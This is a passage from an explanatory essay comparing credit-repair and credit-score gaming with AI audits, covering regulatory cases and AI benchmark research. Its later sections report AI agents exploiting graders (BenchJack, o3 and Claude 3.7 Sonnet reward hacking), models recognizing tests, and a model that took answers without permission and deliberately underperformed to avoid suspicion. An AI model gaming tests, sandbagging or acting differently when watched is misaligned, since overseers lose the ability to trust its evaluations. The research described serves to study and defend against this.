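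The phrase "fully performed" leaves a gap, because a firm can define its service as one month's letters and bill at the end of every month, whether or not any entry disappears. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) Telemarketing Sales Rule closes this gap for firms that sell by phone. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2023), such a firm may not ask for payment until the promised period is over. It must also have given the customer a credit report that shows the promised results and was issued more than six months after the firm achieved them.

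Suppose a firm signs Maria up by phone in January and gets a collection deleted from her credit report in March. It cannot charge her until it has a report from after September that still doesn't show the collection. If the entry returns in May, as deleted entries often do, the firm earns nothing.

Few firms can afford to wait that long, so in practice the rule comes close to a ban on selling credit repair by phone. A firm that signs up 1,000 clients a month and spends $50 a month on each for three months will have spent about $1.2 million by the time the first clients owe it anything.

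However, the rule does not distinguish between true and false entries. A firm that gets a true entry permanently removed has delivered what it promised and may collect its fee.

### The Lexington Law case

In May 2019 the CFPB sued the companies behind Lexington Law and CreditRepair.com, the country's largest credit repair brands. The companies sold by phone and billed clients without waiting the required six months. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Seeks $2.7B Settlement Against Credit Repair Firms For Unlawful Telemarketing Fees* put their combined 2022 revenue at about $388 million.

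On March 10, 2023, the court ruled that the companies had been breaking the telemarketing rule since March 2016. It agreed with the CFPB that the rule applies whether or not a firm promises a specific result. Otherwise a firm could escape the rule by wording its sales script carefully.

The CFPB also alleged that the companies paid marketing partners who lured people with deceptive advertisements, often for consumer loans or rent-to-own homes. When someone called, the partner's agent would recommend credit repair and transfer the call to the companies' sales staff. The court never ruled on these allegations, and the companies neither admitted nor denied them.

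The companies filed for bankruptcy that June and closed about 80 percent of their operations, according to Compliance Cohort's *CFPB to Distribute $1.8 Billion to Millions of Americans Harmed*. The August 30, 2023 settlement set $2.66 billion in redress for customers and $64 million in penalties. It barred the companies from telemarketing credit repair for ten years and made them hire independent auditors every year for at least three years. The companies chose the auditors, but the CFPB's enforcement director had to find them acceptable.

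The redress was almost seven times the companies' yearly revenue, so they could hardly have paid it even without the bankruptcy. In December 2024 the CFPB announced that it was sending $1.8 billion to 4.3 million customers, or about $420 each. This covered about two-thirds of the judgment, but the money came from the agency's victims relief fund, which consists mostly of penalties paid by companies in other cases.

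The case ended phone sales by the biggest seller, but it did not end credit repair. A firm that signs up all its customers online falls outside the telemarketing rule and can keep billing monthly. The companies also kept some of their own phone customers. Those who had signed up again in the spring of 2023 received a notice that they could cancel, and billing continued if they did nothing. Complaints to the CFPB rose steeply after 2023, which does not suggest that closing most of the largest firm reduced credit repair, though complaints are only a rough measure of it.

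Lexington Law was a law firm, so the closure also left some clients without a lawyer. The National Creditors Bar Association's *Lexington Law and Creditrepair.com Enter $2.7 Billion Settlement with CFPB* describes many consumers who believed they had a lawyer but no longer did, or perhaps never had. The lenders' lawyers asked the CFPB how they could communicate with these people.

### Prosecuting the sellers of rented accounts

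Federal law does not ban piggybacking itself, so the FTC has sued sellers over what they told customers and when they charged them. In October 2008 it joined 24 state agencies in a crackdown on 33 credit repair organizations, mainly for claiming that they could remove accurate entries. According to FICO, most settled and went out of business, but RCA Credit Services fought the FTC in court.

RCA claimed that rented accounts would always raise a customer's score into the 700s. The court decided six of the seven counts against RCA without a trial, but this claim went to trial in Tampa. Paul Panichelli, a FICO scientist, testified that in FICO's simulations, added accounts rarely raised scores that high quickly. RCA lost, and the court ordered restitution.

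FICO had a commercial interest in showing that its score was hard to game, but the Federal Reserve Board's simulation supports the same conclusion for people with recent delinquencies. The FTC won this count because the trick was weaker than RCA had advertised. It would have had a harder time making that argument against a seller who promised modest gains to people with thin files.

In 2020 the FTC settled with BoostMyScore, which had promised credit score gains of 100 to 120 points in two to six weeks. The company charged $325 to $4,000, according to ACA International's *FTC said the credit repair company promised "huge" credit score increases*. The FTC alleged that it told cardholders to hide the account rentals from their banks, and that most mortgage underwriters disregard rented accounts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Credit Repair Company Settles FTC Charges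 That It Deceived Consumers* (2020). The judgment was $6,630,678, roughly the company's revenue since 2015. Because the defendants could not pay in full, the FTC agreed to suspend the rest once they had paid $64,863, about 1 percent.

The settlement barred the defendants from selling what the FTC called fake access to another person's credit. The FTC said they could not market a service that adds someone as an authorized user unless that person has actual access to the account. This condition is well chosen because a cardholder who gives a stranger a working card risks the whole credit limit, and few would do that for a couple of hundred dollars a month.

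But the condition binds only the defendants, and BoostMyScore's chief executive had already sold another firm a database of 220 cardholders who were willing to add strangers to their 524 accounts. The firm bought it in December 2019 for $152,500, more than twice what the settlement cost the defendants, according to a later FTC complaint quoted in Rhode's *FTC Shuts Down Credit Repair Using Tradelines, Piggybacking, and Identity Theft Reports*. The FTC then sued the buyer, which traded as The Credit Game and had earlier called itself Wholesale Tradelines, according to Public Citizen's *FTC says credit repair operation was a scam*. The marketplaces that SentiLink counted suggest that others have taken their place.

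### What makes a score sound in law

Regulation B, the rule that made lenders report spouses' shared accounts, also defines a sound scoring system. The Federal Reserve (2010) summarized its four criteria in testimony to Congress:

1. The system rests on data that compare creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants within a reasonable period.
2. Its purpose is to measure applicants' credit risk for legitimate business reasons.
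3. Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it if it stops predicting well.

The last criterion is the one that could expose gaming. In its official interpretation of the regulation, the CFPB (2014) set no fixed interval for revalidation, but it told lenders to revalidate with their own data often enough to keep the system statistically sound. It suggested calculating the delinquency rate for each range of scores or comparing recent applicants with the population used to validate the system.

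The comparison of applicants is quicker because it doesn't depend on waiting to see who defaults. A common measure is the population stability index,

Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

where e is the share of applicants in a score band at validation, a is the share now, and the sum runs over all the bands. Suppose 10 percent of applicants scored above 700 at validation and 20 percent do now. With just two bands, above and below 700, the index is about 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.1 counts as stable, so the lender might overlook the fact that its share of high scorers had doubled. Using more bands would make the index more sensitive, but it still could not show whether applicants had improved or gamed their scores.

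These criteria apply only to systems that use an applicant's age to predict repayment. A system that fails them is still legal, but the lender can consider age only in a more limited way. BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores* explains that credit bureau scores fall outside the definition because they do not use age. Regulation B's revalidation requirement therefore does not cover the scores most lenders rely on.

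Regulation B's "effects test" also gave lenders an indirect reason to test such scores. It let applicants challenge a neutral scoring factor that harmed one group, such as older people or a racial minority, much more than others. A lender could defend the factor by showing a legitimate reason for it, most obviously that it predicted repayment.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test, effective July 21, 2026. The agency argued that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention effects, and that the Federal Reserve Board had relied only on congressional committee reports when it adopted the test. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts sued on October 29 to overturn the changes. Mortgage lenders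 can still face claims based on effects under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has read to allow such claims. Card companies and car lenders now have less reason to check whether each factor justifies the points it adds to a score.

### Guidance from bank supervisors

Bank supervisors' guidance covers credit scores whether or not they use age. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told them to revalidate their scoring models regularly and act when performance deteriorated. It also told them to track overrides, cases in which staff approve someone below the cut-off or reject someone above it. Its examiners had found banks using models for products and places the models weren't designed for, and banks whose records were too poor to show whether a model worked. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on all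 kinds of models, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers relied on it heavily.

On April 17, 2026, the supervisors withdrew both documents and replaced them with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which keeps much of their substance. It recommends comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes and having the model challenged by experts who are independent enough to be objective. It applies the same principles to models that banks buy, even when the seller keeps the formula secret.

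The force of the guidance changed most. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, on which the agencies plan to ask for comments.

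It is hard to show that the stricter version worked. The 1997 guidance was in force during the subprime boom, when models fitted to earlier loans predicted too few defaults. But many subprime lenders, and most of the investors who bought their loans, were not national banks. Even a bank that carefully follows the guidance checks a score only on its own customers and need not publish the result, so if it finds that rented accounts are making its predictions less accurate, other lenders may never hear about it.

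### The case for credit repair firms

Defenders of credit repair argue that bureaus ignore people who dispute errors on their own. Wu told Congress about David Anthony Taylor, a veteran who had sold his house and was about to buy another. According to his lawsuit, Equifax had mixed his file with that of David Allan Taylor, who had a different Social Security number and date of birth. The veteran disputed the entries several times over six months, but Equifax did not correct them. He lost the new house and spent months in a motel.

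A credit repair firm knows the procedure and keeps sending letters after a customer would have given up. Someone with two jobs may reasonably pay for that, as people pay for help with a tax return. The firm also costs less than a lawyer, at least at first.

But Taylor's own letters were honest and specific, and they failed. A firm's template letters would probably have done no better, particularly at a bureau trying to screen out third parties. A lawsuit gives the bureau a stronger reason to act, because under the Fair Credit Reporting Act a bureau that loses pays the consumer's legal fees.

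H.R. 5775, a bill in Congress, would weaken that remedy by abolishing punitive damages under the act, limiting class-action damages to $500,000, and capping lawyers' fees at $100,000 or 40 percent of the award, whichever is less. If a bureau's error harmed 100,000 people, a class action could win them no more than $5 each. H.R. 7588 would go further than the CFPB's 2026 changes to its complaint system. It would make people contact the company and wait 60 days before complaining to the agency, and it would make it harder for anyone else to help them. A House subcommittee considered both bills in April 2026. If both became law, people with false entries would have fewer alternatives to a credit repair firm.

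### Enforcement in late 2026

The CFPB brought the largest of these cases, but its position is uncertain. In September 2026 a third federal judge ruled that the Trump administration's 2025 attempt to halt the agency's funding was unlawful (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). The rulings protect the agency's funding, but it still decides which firms to sue. The Lexington Law settlement required at least three years of independent audits. That minimum period ended in August 2026, though the companies owe the agency yearly compliance reports until 2028.

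The FTC and the states can enforce the Credit Repair Organizations Act without the CFPB, and customers can sue a firm themselves up to five years after a violation.

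## How AI audits work and how their results have been gamed

AI has no equivalent of the FICO score, a single number that most lenders use. In late 2026 a developer or deployer may face several kinds of assessment, each covering something different.

| Assessment | What the assessor examines | Standard | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by an outside body | What a model can do and how it behaves in tests | The evaluator's own tests, often read against the developer's own risk thresholds | The developer, and the public if either side publishes |
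| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organization manages its AI work | An international standard | Customers see the certificate, but seldom the audit report |
| Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act | A high-risk system and its documentation | The Act's requirements | The public sees a declaration, and regulators can demand the file |
| New York City bias audit | How hiring software treats applicants of each sex and race | None that a tool must meet | Anyone who finds the summary on the employer's website |
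| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Whether a developer follows the state's AI safety law | The law and the developer's own safety framework | State officials and the public, with redactions |

Outside evaluation is the type of AI audit closest to a credit check, because it measures the system itself. METR (a US nonprofit), Apollo Research (a safety lab) and the British government's AI Security Institute test models from the largest developers, often before release. A typical evaluation gives a model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and counts the successes. No law specifies which tasks to use, so two evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model. Their agreement with the developer largely determines what evaluators may see and publish.

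An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organization manages its AI work. The standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. A private certification body reads the organization's documents and then checks that staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year, and the organization chooses which of its activities to include. The certificate does not show that any particular model is safe, just as checking that Maria keeps a household budget would not show that she pays her debts on time.

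The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider sells a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness. For most of these systems, the provider does the assessment itself, writes the technical documentation and signs a declaration, with no third-party audit. The nearest counterpart in credit is the low-documentation mortgage, for which applicants gave little or no proof of their income. An outside "notified body" takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

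### New York City and Illinois

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the software. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

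The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and race by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If 100 of 200 men advance to an interview and 90 of 200 women do, the rates are 50 and 45 percent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.9. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum and, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

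Illinois will require audits of large AI developers starting in 2028, under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the third state to impose safety duties on these developers, after California and New York, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor.

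The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

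Every year the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor may see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and up to $3 million for a later one.

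The act does not require the auditor to test any model, and it sets no limit on a model's risk. The framework has to address ten topics, but the developer decides how much to promise on each. Breaking a promise can bring a fine, so a developer has a reason to promise little. In Maria's case, the auditor would check whether she had kept to a budget she wrote herself.

### Publishing the best of 27

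Much of the evidence on gaming comes from benchmarks and leaderboards, because outsiders can study them. Although these are not audits, evaluators use similar tests, and customers often treat a high rank the way lenders treat a high credit score.

In 2025 the leading public ranking of chatbots was Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each chatbot. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested 10. The researchers found no private tests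 by academic labs.

Suppose that a developer submits n equally good versions and that each score equals their true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If the developer publishes the highest score, the average error in it is

σ ∫ z · nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the standard normal density, Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal error falls below z, and the integral runs over all values of z. Numerical integration gives these results.

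| Versions tested | Average error in the published score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | 2.00σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

The best of 27 identical versions scores two standard deviations too high on average. A single test has only a 2.3 percent chance of scoring at least that much too high.

Singh and colleagues measured the error by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are the usual 95 percent intervals, the standard error (σ) is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points too high on average.

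Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality varied among the 27 as much as the random error in their scores, the winner would score about 31 points above the average version, and half of that would be luck. A fresh round of votes on the winner would remove the lucky half. When Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a larger model, they got scores of 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Their simulated gains are less useful, because they report about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the count of private versions does not depend on their simulations.

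The closest parallel in credit is a mortgage lender that buys two scores and uses the higher one, though a developer can choose among as many versions as it can afford to train. A lender's request for a credit report leaves an entry in the borrower's file, while the public leaderboard did not show the private tests. The Arena also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

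Private testing also gave companies data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data from the Arena's contests and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. They also trained a model on mixes containing different shares of Arena data. With none, it won 23.5 percent of comparisons on a test that closely tracks the Arena, and with 70 percent, it won 49.9 percent, but it gained little on other tasks. Credit builder loans similarly raised the scores of people with little installment debt, partly because the formula rewards having that kind of account.

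### Passing tests without doing the tasks

Many newer benchmarks test agents, AI systems that use software tools to complete a task in many steps. A program called a grader then checks the result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley wanted to see how high an agent could score without doing any of the work. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, they built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for weaknesses in a benchmark and exploit them. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks that cover software repair, web browsing, desktop office work and other tasks.

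BenchJack got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, its method worked on only some kinds of task. It found 219 flaws across the ten. The most damaging tended to come from the design of the whole benchmark, such as letting the agent work in the same environment as the grader, or having the grader rely on information that the agent could change. In other cases, the agent could get at the answers. The group had published a similar exercise on eight benchmarks in April. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported scores of 100 percent on six of them and 73 percent on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks. In the May paper, BenchJack could pass more than 90 percent of OSWorld.

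Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to cheat, so their results show how little a high score can mean, but not how often ordinary models cheat. They cite other evidence of ordinary models cheating. METR observed that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the test in more than 30 percent of evaluation runs without being told to. IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, had a reported score of 81.4 percent on a software repair benchmark, but it had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's own history. If it would have failed those tasks without copying, its score would have been about 61 percent.

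It isn't always clear whether an agent has cheated or been clever. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to write one strong program for a game where programs fight each other. The grader ran 100 consecutive rounds against each opponent and let the program keep its memory between rounds. The agent wrote a program that tried two stock strategies, recorded which one won, and used that one for the remaining rounds. It scored well, but the method would not work against an opponent it met only once. In another case, an agent read a chapter it was supposed to summarize and stopped without writing anything, and the grader gave it full marks. That agent benefited from a grading error without gaming the test, like a borrower whose late payment the bank forgot to report.

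Credit repair is the closest parallel in consumer credit to an AI agent deliberately exploiting a test. A credit clinic gets a true entry deleted because the company that reported it misses a deadline, and an agent passes a task because the grader checks the wrong thing. In both cases, the result improves without any change in the quality it should measure. But credit scoring has no equivalent of an agent that can alter its grader, because the bureau runs FICO's formula on its own computers, where borrowers can't change it.

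One round of fixes, also written by a coding agent, stopped BenchJack's original methods from working almost everywhere. But when BenchJack looked for new methods, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Further rounds brought the share below 10 percent on those four, and to zero on OSWorld and on the web browsing test WebArena. Since the same kind of agent both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, a more capable attacker might still find new exploits.

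The other six needed a new design because their agent and grader were not properly separated. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction between closing one recorded route and closing the information channel behind it. FICO settled for filtering out rented accounts because closing the channel would have hurt millions of honest authorized users, but a benchmark designer can lock an agent out of the grader without harming anyone.

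### Staying out of the audit

An employer in New York can largely decide whether the audit law applies to it, whereas a consumer cannot opt out of credit reporting. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit.

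For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each in the fall of 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. An employer with no report may not use such software or may have decided that the law does not cover it, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. They call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One of the other three used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

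Some employers paid for an audit but did not publish it, according to auditors interviewed for a companion study. Publishing a low impact ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the researchers do not know why. Of the 386 ratios in the reports they found, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. If they are right, the published reports overrepresent tools that pass.

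Experian Boost is a close counterpart, because its users can leave out the bills they paid late. The employers that declared themselves exempt resemble the card companies that stopped reporting customers' payments. People have a reason to get a credit file, because lenders usually turn down applicants who don't have one. Job seekers put less pressure on employers to publish an audit, since they seldom know whether one is required and few can afford to turn down a job because it's missing.

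The city did little to find the missing audits. New York State's comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. The comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100percentbronx (2025), said the department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing. The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

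### Audits of missing, borrowed and invented data

Even published audits can provide little information about the employers that post them. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 bias audits published up to November 2024. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results were gone. Only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, though the law requires an audit every year.

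In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, where only nine of 386 ratios were that low. At that rate, an audit with 30 independent ratios would have about an even chance of containing at least one low ratio.

The larger problem is missing data, since many applicants do not state their sex or race. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and the auditors left those people out of the ratios. In the example above, 90 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men advanced. Suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 90 out of 300, or 30 percent, and their impact ratio would be 0.6 instead of 0.9. If all of them were women and all advanced, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these lower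 and upper limits for every audit that gave the number of applicants with missing data. In the worst case for each group, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same makeup as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

The city also lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, so an employer may post an audit that contains very little or no data from its own hiring. This closely resembles piggybacking, since the employer benefits from a record that others created. As with authorized users, the pooled record may still be informative. But employers set different cut-offs for the same tool, and a tool that treats groups equally at one cut-off may not do so at another.

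When there is too little real data, the law allows auditors to use "test data", and 16 percent of the audit reports did so. Some of these audits used applicant scores from a random-number generator, which would show equal treatment whatever the tool does. The closest parallel in credit is a synthetic identity, a good credit record built for a person who doesn't exist. Unlike fraudsters, who hide the fabrication from lenders, these auditors generally disclosed what they had done.

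### When the model recognizes the test

In all these cases, a person or company chose what to submit, or an agent found a weakness in the grader. A model may also behave differently because it has recognized a test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from exploiting a grader, because an agent can come across a flaw in the grader while working on a task, without any sign that it is treating the task as a test.

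Models can often recognize tests. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed several models transcripts from evaluations and from real use. The best model told them apart with an AUC of 83 percent, compared with 92 percent for people. There is also direct evidence that some models act on such beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a test in which models had to choose between what a user wanted and what a grader wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took the conflict for a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. Another model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. The paper also cites Anthropic's report that a version of its Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would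 look suspicious if anyone checks".

These selected examples do not show how common the behavior is, but it can make a riskier model look safer. Suppose that models A and B behave perfectly in the tests they recognize. Model A misbehaves in 5 percent of real uses and recognizes 90 percent of tests, so an evaluator will see it misbehave in 0.5 percent of tests. Model B misbehaves in 2 percent of real uses but recognizes only half of the tests, so the evaluator will see a rate of 1 percent and rank model A as safer. If every model recognized tests equally often, the ranking would be right and the evaluator could correct the rates. Lenders have the same difficulty when some borrowers can inflate their files and others cannot.

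A developer may sincerely want an accurate result and still get a misleading one because its model behaves differently under test. Credit scoring has no counterpart to this, since a credit file cannot change itself when someone asks to see it. The nearest case is Ben, who lowers his card balance for the day the lender checks his score, but he decides to do that himself.

### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

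Training may encourage this. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that aimed to raise its abilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that it could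 finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Further training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model more often followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers, while its choices between two parties that were not graders changed much less. They also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its beliefs about the grader had an average effect of 86 percentage points, compared with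 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 snapshots are not the model that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied across tests. Safety training may reduce reward-seeking, but it also relies on graders, so it could instead teach a model which behavior safety graders reward. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Their experiment did not test whether a released model would treat an outside auditor as another grader.

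A lender has less reason than an AI evaluator to care about motives. A borrower who pays on time only because it raises her score has still paid, and her bank keeps reporting her payments for as long as she has the loan. An evaluator usually sees a model for a few weeks, and much of the model's later use takes place where no grader is watching.

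## What an AI audit should publish, keep hidden and change

Whoever designs an AI audit has to decide how much of it to reveal, what to measure, and when to replace it. Credit scoring companies have faced the same decisions.

FICO keeps its formula secret, yet an industry grew up around gaming the score. Brokers of rented credit accounts could tell from the published scoring categories alone that an old account with a high limit would help, and customers could watch their own scores change.

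According to *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019), the Internal Revenue Service uses a score to choose which tax returns to audit, and keeps both the formula and the scores secret. Unlike borrowers, taxpayers therefore have no score to watch while they experiment. A body that certifies AI systems cannot keep its results secret, because customers and regulators need them, and the developer can learn something about the test from every result.

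### A score that anyone can add up

In Germany, by contrast, the credit bureau SCHUFA, which has records on about 68 million people, switched on March 17, 2026, from a score based on about 250 data points to one based on 12 criteria, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. SCHUFA gives points for each criterion, and the total falls between 100 and 999. Consumers and companies see the same score, and PwC Legal notes that people can in principle calculate their own.

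It is too early to know whether people game the open score more than the old one, because defaults take time to appear. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organizations (vzbv), gives some evidence of how people react to the open score, based on complaints to advice centers from March to May. Some people said they felt forced to think about their score before changing providers, and one said he lost points for regularly switching to cheaper contracts. Staying with an expensive phone company to protect a score is a way of gaming it that costs the customer money.

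Publishing the points did not make the score easy to understand. A man with more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts complained that a score of 695 harmed him. Another person could not find out where SCHUFA had obtained a date in his file. A table of points shows how much a criterion counts, but not why it predicts repayment or whether the underlying data are correct. The advice centers forwarded striking cases, so the complaints do not show how common these problems are.

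### What hidden items protect

Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can game a measure only when it is loosely tied to the quality it stands for, when they can change it, and when they know enough about the formula to change the right features together. They conclude that companies and governments hide too much, partly because a formula that combines many features is hard to game even when it is public.

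That last point is less reassuring in AI. A developer does not have to understand how a test works, because training a model on the test's items (the individual questions or tasks) can raise its score anyway. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that when researchers wrote new problems to match GSM8k, a public set of grade-school math questions, accuracy fell by up to 13 percent for some families of models.

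A test with both public and hidden items can expose gaming. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, published 30 percent of its cases and held back the rest. The researchers then built two systems to exploit the public cases. One received those cases and the experts' answers along with each question, and the other was a small model trained to memorize them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly lower on the hidden ones.

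The size of the test determines how small a difference an auditor can detect. If an honest model gets a share p of the items right, and the test has n₁ public and n₂ hidden items of equal difficulty, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about

√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

If a model answers 80% of items correctly, the standard error of the difference between its scores on 300 public items and 700 hidden ones is 2.8 percentage points. A gap three times as large, about 8 points, would be strong evidence that the model had learned the public items. To detect a 3-point gap with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 7,600 items in total, split in the same proportion.

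Hidden items also have to stay hidden during the test. An auditor who tests a model through the developer's ordinary online interface sends the developer every item. Contracts can forbid the developer from keeping them, but an accidental leak into later training data is hard to rule out. Auditors could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but developers rarely hand over a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

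*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that kept a model's weights secret from the tester and the test prompts secret from the developer. The test ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt whatever is in memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. After each side checked a signed record of the software inside, Google DeepMind sent in the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the nonprofit AVERI sent in prompts that no model had ever processed, from a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The enclave ran the test and released the results. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a similar test with its own prompts.

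The enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together to break it. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the record of the software. Some of the model's code was secret, so AVERI could not check all of it. The model fit on one graphics chip, while the largest models would need many connected machines. An enclave does not hide the test items from the model, which may still detect that it is being tested.

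*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) lists three ways test material can reach a model. The model may have seen it in training, it may look it up during the test, or the evaluator's setup may reveal it, for example by putting a reference answer in the prompt. An enclave with no internet access helps with the first two. The third is the auditor's mistake, and outsiders are less likely to find it if they can't see the items.

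### Errors that only openness reveals

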